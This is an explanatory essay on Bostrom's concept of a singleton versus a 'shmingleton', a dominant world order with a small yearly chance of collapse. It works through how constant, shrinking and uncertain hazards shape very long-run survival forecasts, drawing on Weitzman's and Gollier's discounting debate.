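# Singletons and shmingletons: how a small yearly chance of collapse changes long-run forecasts

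## What a singleton is, and how a shmingleton differs

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the term by the late 1990s in discussions of humanity's long-term future. It now appears regularly in writing about world government, superintelligence (artificial intelligence far more capable than any human) and the very distant future. Some writers assume that a singleton stays in place once it exists. A shmingleton is a world order in which one agency dominates and is very hard to dislodge, but has a small chance each year of losing its position.

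An observer could hardly tell a singleton from a shmingleton over a decade or a century. But a shmingleton faces a small chance of collapse every year, so over a million years a forecast that holds for a singleton can fail for a shmingleton. How much the two concepts differ depends on what "singleton" means, and Bostrom has not always defined it the same way.

### Bostrom's definition

A singleton, as Bostrom (2005) defines it in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world with one agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

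"Agency" is a broad word in this definition. Cells combine into organisms, and people into firms and states, and each combination can count as an agency one level above its members. Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018), an essay on a personal blog, defines a highest-level agency as one that is not part of any higher-level agency. By that test the world has many highest-level agencies today, because no higher body can command the great powers. A singleton has exactly one highest-level agency, which includes every other agency in its domain.

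In Bostrom's examples, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine would also be one if nothing else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind transferred to a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, if it came to dominate the world.

Other examples on Bostrom's list have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who holds them would together be an agency in his sense. Another example is a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, an outsider gains by joining, so self-interest alone can spread the code to everybody. If the code is also detailed enough to steer world society towards common goals, the result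 is a singleton.

A singleton could contain many kinds of agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its goals by election. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions but otherwise leaves people alone, so that they barely notice it from day to day. He warns against picturing a large human bureaucracy, rigid and prone to micromanaging. But Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, in *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, point out that a singleton need not support a civilization and might destroy one on coming to power.

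World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one kind of singleton, and some world governments would not be singletons. Bostrom's example is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies or alien civilizations within reach. That government would have no rival on Earth, but there would be no single agency at the top, because it would be in contact with at least one other agency that answers to nobody.

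The colonies also affect the power to prevent threats. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how a threat might arise. In his scenario, expeditions settle other stars, their descendants grow powerful and very strange, and Earth may soon have to compete with them for control of its own planet. A government that cannot rule this out lacks the first of Bostrom's two powers. Distance matters because Bostrom allows that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided that they are too far apart to affect one another. A government could therefore stop being a singleton while still controlling all of Earth, simply because colonists it used to govern had become independent.

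According to Bostrom, all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. In these problems, parties acting in their own interest produce a result they would all rather avoid. His examples include arms races, races to colonize space that burn up resources everyone could have shared, and evolutionary pressures that push a population toward a terrible outcome. He also includes the danger that one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest.

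The drawback is that everything depends on a single system. When a single state stagnates today, other states can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do any of this, so how long a singleton lasts matters at least as much for bad ones as for good ones.

### How the wording has changed

In November 1998, Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. It could contain many independent minds instead of a unified one, and had "more to do with global efficiency". His test case was the Darwinian race to colonize space described in a paper by Hanson. Such a race could not happen under a singleton because it would waste resources on a global scale. He left open what purpose the efficiency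 would serve, though one possible goal was to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion. The message contains nothing about preventing threats or about permanence.

The 2006 paper is far more demanding, because of the word "any" in "prevent any threats". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is less demanding. It again lists possible forms (a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI, a strong set of self-enforcing global norms, even an alien overlord), but it defines a singleton only as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. The 2006 paper had treated that ability as a property singletons share, rather than as the definition. The book's definition no longer requires the ability to prevent every threat.

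The 2014 wording implies some security, since an agency presumably could not solve *all* major coordination problems if rivals kept challenging it. But that security need not be permanent. A government could end arms races for four hundred years and then fall apart, and it would still have met the definition during that time.

Other people have defined the term more loosely or more strictly. In the wiki entry that Pablo created for the Effective Altruism Forum, humanity is a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent, which is a matter of degree and involves no condition about the future. Other definitions came from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. In the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, diegocaleiro suggested that a singleton might be able only to hold evolutionary competition in check. Another reader, paulfchristiano, replied that such a limited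 singleton would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would even mean. A third, Sebastian_Hagen, took the word to mean an entity that has attained ultimate power in society and keeps it. The following week's post, *Superintelligence 8*, interpreted "singleton" in one argument of Bostrom's sixth chapter as meaning internally coordinated and without opponents.

The phrase "keeps it" makes a claim about duration that "no opponents" does not. The LessWrong entry, by Alex_Altair and colleagues, falls somewhere between the two. It retains the power to prevent internal and external threats and credits a singleton with "strong stability", but does not call it eternal. The most extreme version appears in Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023), which describes a common set of assumptions about advanced AI, under which a singleton is bound to become so stable, secure and good at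 correcting its own errors that its power is in effect immortal. The article presents this as something people presume, and at that level of generality it is little more than a presumption.

"Singleton" also has a narrower use that concerns form, not stability. Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026) uses the word for one ultra-powerful AI, built by the most trustworthy people, who happened to get there first. It contrasts this with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Readers who know the word from current debates about AI may have this meaning in mind. It leaves out the world republic and the moral code, though a shmingleton could take either form.

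### Being able to prevent threats, and lasting forever

Bostrom was cautious about permanence even in the 2006 paper. Near the end, he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it effectively prevent internal challenges from emerging.

The word "might" suggests that the definition is more naturally read as describing what the agency is able to do, with permanence as a further property that some singletons might achieve. If the power to prevent any threat already guaranteed an endless future, every singleton would be perpetually stable and there would be no condition to add. This reading is not certain, because the paper is a write-up of informal remarks from 2002 and Bostrom may not have chosen each word with this question in mind. The condition he attaches to permanence also looks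 a lot like half of the power he has already put into the definition, which makes the distinction less clear.

In any case, it helps to keep apart three things that are easy to run together:

- The agency has the ability now. For every threat that could arise today, there is something it could do that would stop the threat.
- The agency never fails to use the ability. Whenever a threat arises, it does what is needed, in time.
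- The agency lasts forever. No year ever comes in which its supremacy ends.

An agent can have an ability and still sometimes fail to use it. A chess grandmaster is able to hold certain drawn endgames against any opponent, but a tired one occasionally loses them. Similarly, an agency that could crush any rebellion might misread a report and act a week too late. The ability can also fade, so a perfect record so far does not guarantee future success. Equipment wears out, officials forget the reasons for old precautions, and inventors develop weapons that existing defences cannot stop.

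To get from "can prevent any threat" to "will last forever", we have to assume that the agency always uses its ability successfully and never loses it. If both assumptions hold, and "any threat" covers everything that could end the agency's supremacy, then permanence follows. If either assumption could fail, the agency may have some yearly chance of collapse, however small.

The phrase "prevent any threats" is itself loose. It could refer to threats one at a time or to all of them together. A government with enough reserves to put down any single revolt, for example, may still fall to six in the same month. "Prevent" is also often a matter of degree. Doctors say that a vaccine prevents measles although they know that a few vaccinated people will catch it. If the phrase is taken completely literally, perhaps nothing satisfies it, because *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically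 Exists, 2018) argues that there may be threats that no agency of any kind could avert.

### The shmingleton

Philosophers sometimes put "shm-" in front of a word to name an invented concept that closely resembles a familiar one, as Saul Kripke did with "schmidentity" and David Enoch with "shmagency". The first use of "shmingleton" has not been traced.

A shmingleton is a world order with one dominant, highly resilient agency whose yearly probability of collapse is small but not zero. In a *strict singleton*, by contrast, that probability is exactly zero. "Small" has no official cut-off, so an order with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse per year and an order with a one-in-a-billion chance are both shmingletons, although their prospects are very different.

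Collapse means the end of the agency's supremacy, whether or not humanity or its successors survive. If a world government orders its regional armies to disarm and cannot force two that refuse, the world then has three powers at the top. The old order has collapsed, even if nobody has died. A war or an asteroid that killed everyone would also be a collapse, and so would the replacement of one singleton by another. In the Overcoming Bias essay, Hanson allows that the present civilization may fall through cultural drift and the decay of government, and that a new world civilization may replace it and continue the trend towards a single world government. Such a future could contain a long series of dominant agencies, each of which collapses.

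Value drift is a change in the agency's aims while its supremacy continues. Imagine a world republic whose founders wrote a charter to protect individual liberty. Each generation of judges reads the charter a little differently, and after five hundred years the courts hold that a citizen's first duty is obedience. The republic has not collapsed, since the same offices are still in charge and no rival has ever appeared. But someone who had predicted five hundred years of liberty because the republic was stable would have been badly wrong, even if the yearly probability of collapse had been zero.

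The line between value drift and collapse is not always sharp. If a faction of generals takes over the world government's highest office and uses it for new purposes, this is value drift if the agency is the office, which remains supreme with different aims, but collapse if the agency was the group that held the office, which has lost its supremacy. Similarly, in Bostrom's example of a singleton that consists of shared values, the order drifts if everyone's values shift together, but if they shift apart there is no longer one agency, because the agreement was what made it one. Anyone estimating the yearly probability of collapse therefore has to specify first which agency they mean.

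With these terms in hand, it is possible to go through the wordings and ask whether a shmingleton is still a singleton.

| Wording | What the agency needs | Is a shmingleton a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 message | Global efficiency of some kind | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2006 paper, read as a present ability | The means to stop any threat that could arise now | Yes, if collapse would come from a lapse or from later loss of the ability |
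| Bostrom, 2006 paper, read as a guarantee | Certain success against every threat, always | No |
| Bostrom's 2014 book | The ability to solve all major global coordination problems | Yes, for as long as it lasts |
| Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo | Humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent | Yes, for as long as it does |
| The presumption that Palladium describes | Power that is in effect immortal | No |

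Under most of these definitions, shmingletons and strict singletons are both kinds of singleton. A shmingleton is excluded only if the definition requires a guarantee against collapse.

This is partly a disagreement about words, but it becomes a problem when one argument uses two of the definitions. A writer might show that some future agency could solve every major coordination problem, call it a singleton, and then reason about the next billion years as though it were certain to still exist. Evidence about what an agency can do at a given time doesn't show that it will last. That requires evidence about how often very capable agencies fail, which is much harder to study.

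### The singleton hypothesis

In his 2006 paper, Bostrom also presents the singleton hypothesis, the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

Bostrom's main argument is historical. People have organized themselves in larger and larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues it ends in a single unit. New technology could contribute, for instance if a group with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence used that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Catastrophe might also contribute, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But Bostrom also says that cryptography may make it harder for a centralized singleton to form, and that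 people may resist if the drawbacks and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits.

The number of separate political units has fallen from hundreds of thousands of bands to about two hundred states, but this trend is weak evidence that one agency will eventually hold power that no other can challenge. Several great powers have never given way to one such agency. In Overcoming Bias' *Is World Government Inevitable?*, Hanson reaches a similar conclusion to Bostrom's and leans towards thinking that a world government, or a government of the solar system, is very likely in the long run. But he also quotes a 1950 essay in which Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, the century would end with humanity extinct, thrown back into barbarism or united under a single government. None of these happened, even though a world government had considerable public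 support in the United States. In a March 1951 poll that Hanson cites, 49% of Americans wanted to strengthen the United Nations into a world government that could control the armed forces of all nations, and 36% did not.

Bostrom's hypothesis has no date, so it cannot fail in the way Russell's prediction did. "Eventually" could mean in a hundred years or in a hundred thousand.

The hypothesis is also only about whether a singleton will form, not whether it will last. Under the 2014 wording, it would be true if a world government formed in 2200, solved every major coordination problem for seven centuries and broke up in 2900. Someone fully convinced of the hypothesis can therefore still be quite unsure who, if anyone, will be in charge in the year 3000.

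## How a constant yearly probability of collapse adds up

How unsure that person should be depends largely on the yearly hazard, the probability that the order collapses in a given year if it has lasted until then.

### From one year to many

A small yearly risk builds up over time. The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a house on a "100-year" floodplain, which has a 1% chance of flooding in any given year and a 26% chance of flooding at least once over a 30-year mortgage.

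The easiest way to get this figure is to work out the chance that the house stays dry for all thirty years. It has a 99% chance of staying dry in the first year. In 99% of those cases it also stays dry in the second, so the chance of two dry years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For thirty dry years the chance is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one flood is about 26%. Adding 1% thirty times would give 30%, which is too high because it counts a house more than once if it floods in more than one year.

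A shmingleton works the same way. If its yearly hazard is p, it gets through any one year with probability 1 − p. Its chance of still being in place after T years, written S(T), is that number multiplied by itself T times:

S(T) = (1 − p)^T

The hazard p can combine how often crises come with how dangerous they are. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post on survival statistics, gives a simple model of human extinction in which the hazard is the rate of disasters multiplied by the chance that a disaster is fatal. By the same reasoning, a world government that faces a serious revolt once a century and loses to one revolt in ten thousand has a yearly hazard of one in a million.

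If the yearly hazard is one in n and n is large, the order's chance of lasting n years is just under 37%. With a hazard of one in 10, its chance of lasting 10 years is 34.9%. With one in 100, its chance of lasting 100 years is 36.6%, and with one in 1,000, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 36.8%. As n grows, this chance approaches 1/e, where e is a mathematical constant equal to about 2.718.

So any order with a small hazard p has about a 37% chance of lasting 1/p years. To last twice as long, it has to beat those odds twice, which gives 37% of 37%, or about 14%. A period of T years contains pT stretches of this length, so

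S(T) ≈ e^(−pT)

The approximation is very accurate when p is small. For a yearly probability of collapse of one in a million, it is off by only about 0.05% of the true value even after a billion years.

### Mean lifetime and half-life

If the order's yearly probability of collapse is a constant p, its mean lifetime is 1/p years. For a probability of one in a million, that is a million years. To derive the formula, call the mean M. The order always enters its first year, which counts as one year. It survives that year with probability 1 − p, and because the probability of collapse has not changed, its expected remaining lifetime is again M years. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p.

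The actual gaps between events can be much shorter or longer than the mean. In a thousand years of river records, USGS would expect about ten "100-year" floods, but two of them might come 15 years apart and another two 150 years apart.

The half-life of an order is the time it has an even chance of surviving. The chance of surviving T years, about e^(−pT), falls to one half when pT is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), so the half-life is about 0.693/p years. A shmingleton with a yearly hazard p of one in a million has a half-life of about 693,000 years.

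Engineers use the same two figures, the half-life and the mean lifetime, for equipment that fails at a constant rate, and *Exponential*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, lists both. The half-life is shorter than the mean because a few very long survivors pull the average up. About 63% of such orders collapse before they reach the mean lifetime, so a world government with an "expected lifetime of a million years" will probably be gone before the million years are up.

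*Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that under a constant hazard, an order's expected remaining lifetime stays the same however long it has already lasted. A shmingleton that has lasted five million years still has a half-life of 693,000 years, the same as on its first day.

### One in a million, and other hazards

With a constant yearly chance of collapse of one in a million, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 99.9%. Over a million years it is 37%, over ten million it is about one in 22,000, and over a billion it is about 10^(−434). That last figure is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 1,440 times in a row, because a billion years contains about 1,440 half-lives.

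Survival probabilities for three yearly hazards, with a strict singleton for comparison:

| Yearly hazard (p) | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict singleton) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10^(−9), one in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 10^(−6), one in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% | 10^(−434) |
| 10^(−4), one in 10,000 | 90% | 10^(−43) | 10^(−434) | 10^(−43,430) |

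A yearly risk of one in 10,000 can seem either safe or hopeless, depending on the period considered. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to a model of human extinction in which the yearly risk never fell below that level. The reader calculated a 10^(−43) chance of surviving another million years and said the model basically assumed that a long-lived technological civilization was impossible. The model's author replied that the same risk leaves a 99% chance of surviving each century. Both calculations are correct. The mean survival time at this risk is 10,000 years, which is a hundred times longer than a century but only a hundredth of a million years.

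No one has measured the yearly chance that a world order will collapse, because there has never been one to observe. But human extinction would end any world order, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the length of time humans have survived to limit the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been one in 14,000, they would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the risk was almost certainly lower. By a weaker standard of proof, the researchers put it below one in 87,000, or below one in 870,000 if the record includes the two million years of the genus *Homo*. The true risk could be much smaller than these upper bounds. The bounds also leave out dangers that early humans did not face, such as nuclear war,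 and any collapse of government that does not kill everyone.

The nearest comparison for the one-in-a-billion row is a limit that Tegmark and Bostrom proposed in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* for catastrophes from outside that would wipe out life on Earth. Their argument used the date when the Earth formed. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objects that under a constant hazard a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it formed, so the hazard can't be inferred from the date.

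### How small the hazard has to be

The formula can also be used to find the yearly hazard that a given lifetime requires. For an even chance of lasting T years, p has to be about 0.693/T. That is about one in 1,400 per year for a thousand years, and one in 1.4 billion per year for a billion years. For a 99% chance that the order lasts a billion years, the yearly hazard has to be about one in a hundred billion.

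Accepting a much lower chance of long-term survival doesn't allow a much higher yearly risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) calculates that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of humanity surviving for a billion years would require an extinction risk of about 1.6 in a million per century, although his formula gives about 1.8. The 1.8 figure is equivalent to a risk of roughly 1.8 × 10^(−8) per year, only about 27 times the yearly risk that would give an even chance.

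Thorstad argues that a seemingly tiny change in the total odds can require a huge change in the risk per period. Many of the researchers he discusses put the risk of extinction this century at 15 to 20%, which is about a hundred thousand times too high for even that very slim chance of survival. Similarly, under a constant hazard, a government must be extraordinarily secure in every century to have even a small chance of lasting a billion years.

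The hazard also has to include every cause of collapse. When the separate risks are small, they can be added. Suppose a world government has a yearly risk of collapse of nine in ten million from coups and one in ten million from asteroids, for a total of one in a million. A perfect asteroid defence would raise its mean lifetime from 1 million years to only about 1.1 million, because the risk from coups would remain.

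Backups have a similar limit. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that if an event that would destroy every copy of something at once has a constant yearly probability ε, the chance of that thing surviving n years is at most (1 − ε)^n. A government with a thousand duplicate capitals is well protected against losing any one of them. But if one computer virus could disable them all, the probability of that event limits how long the government is likely to last, and building more capitals would not help.

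### Why the product pT decides the forecast

The survival probability in the table is 10^(−434) both for a yearly hazard of one in a million over a billion years and for one of one in 10,000 over ten million years. In both cases, the yearly hazard p multiplied by the number of years T is 1,000. Apart from a negligible approximation error, the survival probability depends only on this product. If the hazard is a thousand times smaller, a civilization has the same chance of surviving a period a thousand times longer.

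When pT is far below 1, a shmingleton and a strict singleton give nearly the same forecast. The shmingleton's chance of collapse is then roughly pT, the sum of the yearly risks, so at pT = 0.01 it has a 99% chance of still being there. When pT is far above 1, such as 10, the shmingleton has almost certainly collapsed, though a new dominant agency may have formed since, whereas the strict singleton is certain to be in place. Most of the drop in the shmingleton's chance of survival happens between a pT of about 0.1, where it is 90%, and 3, where it is 5%.

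Calling an order "extremely stable" therefore means little without giving a period. Over any fixed period, the difference between the two kinds of order is negligible if the hazard is small enough, but any constant hazard above zero makes the difference enormous over a long enough period. Eubanks points out that under any constant hazard above zero, the chance of surviving forever is exactly zero. Under a constant hazard, then, only a strict singleton could be "perpetually stable", as Bostrom suggests a singleton might be.

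How precisely we need to know p depends on how far ahead we are forecasting. Suppose we know only that p is between one in a billion and one in a million. For a forecast of the next thousand years, this uncertainty hardly matters, since the probability of survival is at least 99.9% either way. For a forecast of the next billion years, the probability of survival could be anywhere from 37% to 10^(−434).

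### When the formula applies

The formula uses the same hazard for every year. NIST recommends this model for the long middle period of a product's life, when the failure rate is flat and early failures and wear are not a concern. A world government might not have such a period. It could be most fragile in its first decades, before its armies reliably obey it, or it could decay slowly as officials grow careless. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the same formula works with the average hazard over the period, so fluctuations that average out do no harm. A lasting trend matters more, and a hazard that falls towards zero fast enough can leave some chance of surviving forever.

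The formula also assumes that past events don't affect the present risk. But a government that has just put down a revolt may have empty arsenals and be easier to overthrow the following year. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* considers a similar case, in which a population recovers slowly from disasters and is more vulnerable until it does. Over periods much longer than the recovery time, the result is the same kind of curve with a slightly higher hazard, so this kind of dependence has little effect on the accuracy of a very long forecast.

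Finally, the formula requires us to know p exactly, and in practice we never do. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, compares this uncertainty to holding either a fair coin or one that always lands heads, without knowing which. Each new head makes it more likely that the coin always lands heads. Similarly, if we do not know how secure a world government is, every century it survives is some evidence that its hazard is low, even if the hazard never changes. Putting an average guess for p into the formula therefore makes long survival look less likely than it is.

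## When the yearly probability falls or is unknown

An order is certain to collapse eventually if its yearly chance of collapse stays constant above zero. But if that chance shrinks quickly enough, the order has a good chance of lasting forever, even though it could collapse in any year.

### Hazards that shrink

Write p_t for the hazard in year t of an order's existence. The survival probability is then

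S(T) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_T)

Suppose a world government's hazard in year t is 0.01/t², which is 1% in the first year, 0.25% in the second, 0.01% in the tenth and one in a million in the hundredth. The hazard never reaches zero, but its sum over infinitely many years is only about 0.0164. The government's chance of ever collapsing cannot be greater than this sum, so it has at least a 98.3% chance of lasting forever. The actual chance is about 98.4%.

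Now suppose the hazard is 0.01/t. It again starts at 1% but falls more slowly, to 0.1% in the tenth year and 0.01% in the hundredth. This government is certain to collapse eventually, but it has about an 81% chance of lasting a billion years, by which time its hazard is one in a hundred billion.

If the hazard in year t is 0.01/t, it falls from 0.01/T to half of that between year T and year 2T. The hazards over those T years add up to about 0.7%, however large T is. The government therefore faces a further risk of about 0.7% each time its age doubles, and the total keeps growing. If the hazard is 0.01/t² instead, each doubling carries about half the risk of the one before, and the total stays small.

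Eventual collapse can take a very long time. If the probability of collapse in year t is 0.01/t, the chance of survival does not fall to one half until about 7 × 10^29 years have passed. The expected lifetime is infinite, because a few extremely long survivals raise the average without limit.

If every yearly hazard is below 1, the chance of lasting forever is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum.

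If the sum of the yearly hazards is finite, the hazards after some year N add up to less than one half, so an order that reaches year N has a better than even chance of never collapsing. It also has some chance of reaching year N, because N is finite and no year before it is certain to be fatal. If the sum is infinite, then because 1 − p is never greater than e^(−p), the chance of surviving T years is at most e^(−(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T)), which falls to zero as the sum grows. With a constant hazard the sum is pT, which gives the familiar e^(−pT).

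### Hazard floors

A hazard floor is a minimum yearly hazard greater than zero. If the floor is f, the hazards over T years add up to at least fT. That total grows without limit, so collapse is eventually certain, and the chance of lasting T years is at most (1 − f)^T. A government might start with a hazard of 1% and improve its security for ten thousand years, until the hazard reaches a floor of one in ten million and stays there. A government that survives that long will last another ten million years on average.

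So a shmingleton is certain to collapse eventually if its yearly hazards add up without limit, but not merely because they are never zero. Hazards with a floor add up without limit, and so do some without one, such as a hazard of 0.01/t. Another example is a government that is safe in most years but has a succession crisis once every thousand years, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing power each time. Its hazard has no floor because it is usually zero, but the crises recur indefinitely, so one of them will eventually end the government.

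A forecast with an end date depends only on the total hazard up to that date, so an order that could last forever may be less likely to reach it than one that is sure to collapse eventually. An order with a constant yearly hazard of one in a trillion will certainly collapse one day, but it has a 99.9% chance of lasting a billion years. The order with a hazard of 0.01/t² has only a 98.4% chance of lasting that long, although it will probably last forever if it gets through its first few decades.

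In a discussion that AGB opened on the Effective Altruism Forum (*AGB's Quick takes*, 2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt describes a simple model of how a hazard could keep falling. Each member of a population leaves a random number of descendants, 1.1 on average. A family line that starts with one individual has about an 82% chance of dying out. The lines in the model die out independently, so the chance that all of them die out is about 14% with ten founders and about four in a billion with a hundred. A population that survives its risky early generations keeps growing, and the danger shrinks so fast that the population is "pretty much safe". A comment in another Forum discussion, *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, makes a similar point about humanity. If separate parts of humanity survive or die independently, the probability of losing all of them falls exponentially with their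 number.

Cotton-Barratt calls his model too optimistic because it leaves out crises that strike everyone at once. Some of these might occur even if a civilization with great resources did all it could to prevent them, and their rate would be a hazard floor. He thinks the known dangers from outside set only a very low minimum for this rate, though there may be others nobody has noticed. He finds the risks a civilization creates for itself harder to bound. He can imagine extremely stable political systems, but warns that they might be "utterly horrific to us".

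Population growth would protect a singleton less than it would protect a species. A world government's population could grow a thousandfold while a coup in the capital remained as dangerous as before. To escape certain collapse, the government would have to keep making failures at the top rarer forever.

Growing wealth might lower the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that technological development can indirectly reduce existential risk by bringing forward technical solutions and by making society richer, which makes a planner willing to pay more for safety. A world government could likewise spend more on its own security as it grew richer. But this would give it a chance of lasting forever only if the extra spending kept lowering the hazard faster than in proportion to 1/t. Risk may be increasing, though, at least for now. AGB thinks that a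 look at the specific risks humanity faces suggests that they are rising.

### When nobody knows the hazard

A forecaster who does not know the hazard can consider several possible values and give each a credence, or degree of belief.

Suppose you have 10% credence that a new world government is a strict singleton, which is certain to last, and 90% credence that its hazard is a constant one in a million per year. With the constant hazard, its chance of lasting ten million years is about 0.0045%. Weighted by your credences, the first hypothesis contributes 10% and the second about 0.004%. The total chance is just over 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the hypothesis you thought unlikely.

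Averaging the hazards first would understate the chance of lasting ten million years by a factor of more than eight hundred. The average is 0.9 in a million per year, and an order with exactly that hazard has only a 0.012% chance of lasting that long.

If the government does last that long, your credence that it is a strict singleton should rise from 10% to about 99.96%, because strict singletons account for 10 percentage points of the 10.004% total probability of surviving. But after a thousand years your credence has barely moved from 10%, and after a million years it is still only 23%.

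But the 99.96% depends on considering only two hypotheses. Suppose you start with 5% credence in a strict singleton, 5% in a hazard of one in a billion and 90% in a hazard of one in a million. After ten million years you would have almost ruled out the one-in-a-million hazard, but you would still be split nearly evenly between the other two, because an order with a hazard of one in a billion also has a 99% chance of lasting that long. Long survival is much weaker evidence that a hazard is zero than that it is low, since a small enough hazard above zero can explain any finite record almost as well.

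The same thing happens when credence is spread smoothly over many hazards. Suppose that the mean of the possible hazards, m, is one in a million and that lower hazards are more probable than higher ones, with the probability density proportional to e^(−p/m). Averaging the survival probabilities over this spread gives

S(T) = 1/(1 + mT)

This falls far more slowly than e^(−mT). Over a billion years it gives a survival probability of about one in a thousand, instead of 10^(−434).

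| What the forecaster believes | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 10 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is exactly one in a million | 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% | 10^(−434) |
| Hazard is spread out, with a mean of one in a million | 99.9% | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10% strict singleton, 90% one in a million | 99.9% | 43% | 10% | 10% |

The forecasts for a billion years differ almost entirely because of how much credence each forecaster gives to hazards very close to zero.

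Uncertainty can also lower a forecast. Someone who is sure that a world government is a strict singleton would give it a 100% chance of lasting a billion years. But Linch, a commenter in the discussion that AGB started, guesses that fairly good forecasters are wrong between 0.1% and 5% of the time when they are utterly confident about a new, well-defined question. If we allow a 5% chance that the government is a shmingleton with a yearly hazard of one in a million, its chance of lasting a billion years falls to 95%.

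### Weitzman's lowest rate

Economists use the same mathematics to study how much to spend today on benefits in the distant future. They convert future money into present value with a discount rate, which reduces its value by a fixed proportion for each year of delay, just as a constant hazard reduces an order's chance of still being in place. At 5% a year, a dollar that arrives in 200 years is worth less than a hundredth of a cent today.

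Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asks what to do when nobody knows what the rate will be. He considers several scenarios, each with its own probability and long-run rate, and argues that we should average the discount factors and not the rates. The discount factor is the proportion of a dollar's value that is left at time t. If scenario 1 has probability w_1 and a constant rate r_1, and so on, the average factor is

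A(t) = w_1 e^(−r_1 t) + w_2 e^(−r_2 t) + …

The effective rate at which A(t) shrinks is an average of the rates in the scenarios, weighted by each scenario's current share of A(t). Scenarios with high rates lose their share fastest, so as t grows, the scenario with the lowest rate comes to make up nearly all of A(t), and the effective rate approaches that lowest rate. Weitzman also shows that, when the rate in each scenario is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates. It therefore falls fastest while scenarios with very different rates still have large shares, and levels off once one scenario dominates.

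If we replace the discount rates with hazards, A(t) becomes the survival probability. In the example with 10% credence in a strict singleton, the lowest hazard is zero, so the survival probability levels off at 10%. If the lowest hazard were one in a billion instead, the survival probability would level off near 10% for many millions of years, but it would fall to about 3.7% after a billion years and keep falling.

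All this assumes that the hazard is a lasting feature of the order. Suppose instead that a new constitution comes into force every thousand years, each with a 10% chance of a zero hazard and a 90% chance of a hazard of one in a million. The chance of lasting ten million years would then be 0.012%, the same as for an order with the average hazard, because no government would keep a zero hazard for long. Weitzman notes a similar limit to his own result. If low interest rates can last for a very long time but not forever, the result can hold for centuries in the far-distant future but fail for even more distant millennia. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper that used two centuries of data on US interest rates, likewise finds that lower rates should be used for the distant future when future rates are both uncertain and "highly correlated over time".

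### Gollier's objection and the replies

Averaging a different quantity gives the opposite result. *Maximizing the expected net future value* (Gollier, 2003) compares two ways to invest a dollar for 200 years. A safe project earns 1% a year and returns about $7. The capital market will earn either 5% a year or nothing, with equal probability, so it returns either about $17,000 or the original dollar. The average is about $8,600, so a planner who maximizes the expected future value should reject the safe project.

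Under Weitzman's rule, the planner should accept the project. The $7 payoff is worth $7 today if the market rate is zero and almost nothing if the rate is 5%, so its average value today is more than $3.50, while the project costs only $1. Gollier proves that under his own rule the effective rate rises with the length of the investment and approaches the *highest* possible rate.

He doubted both rules, including his own, because neither was based on people's actual preferences. "I believe that we are both wrong," he wrote. In his view, the rules differ in who bears the risk. Averaging present values implicitly leaves the risk with the current generation, while averaging future values leaves it with the people who receive the payout.

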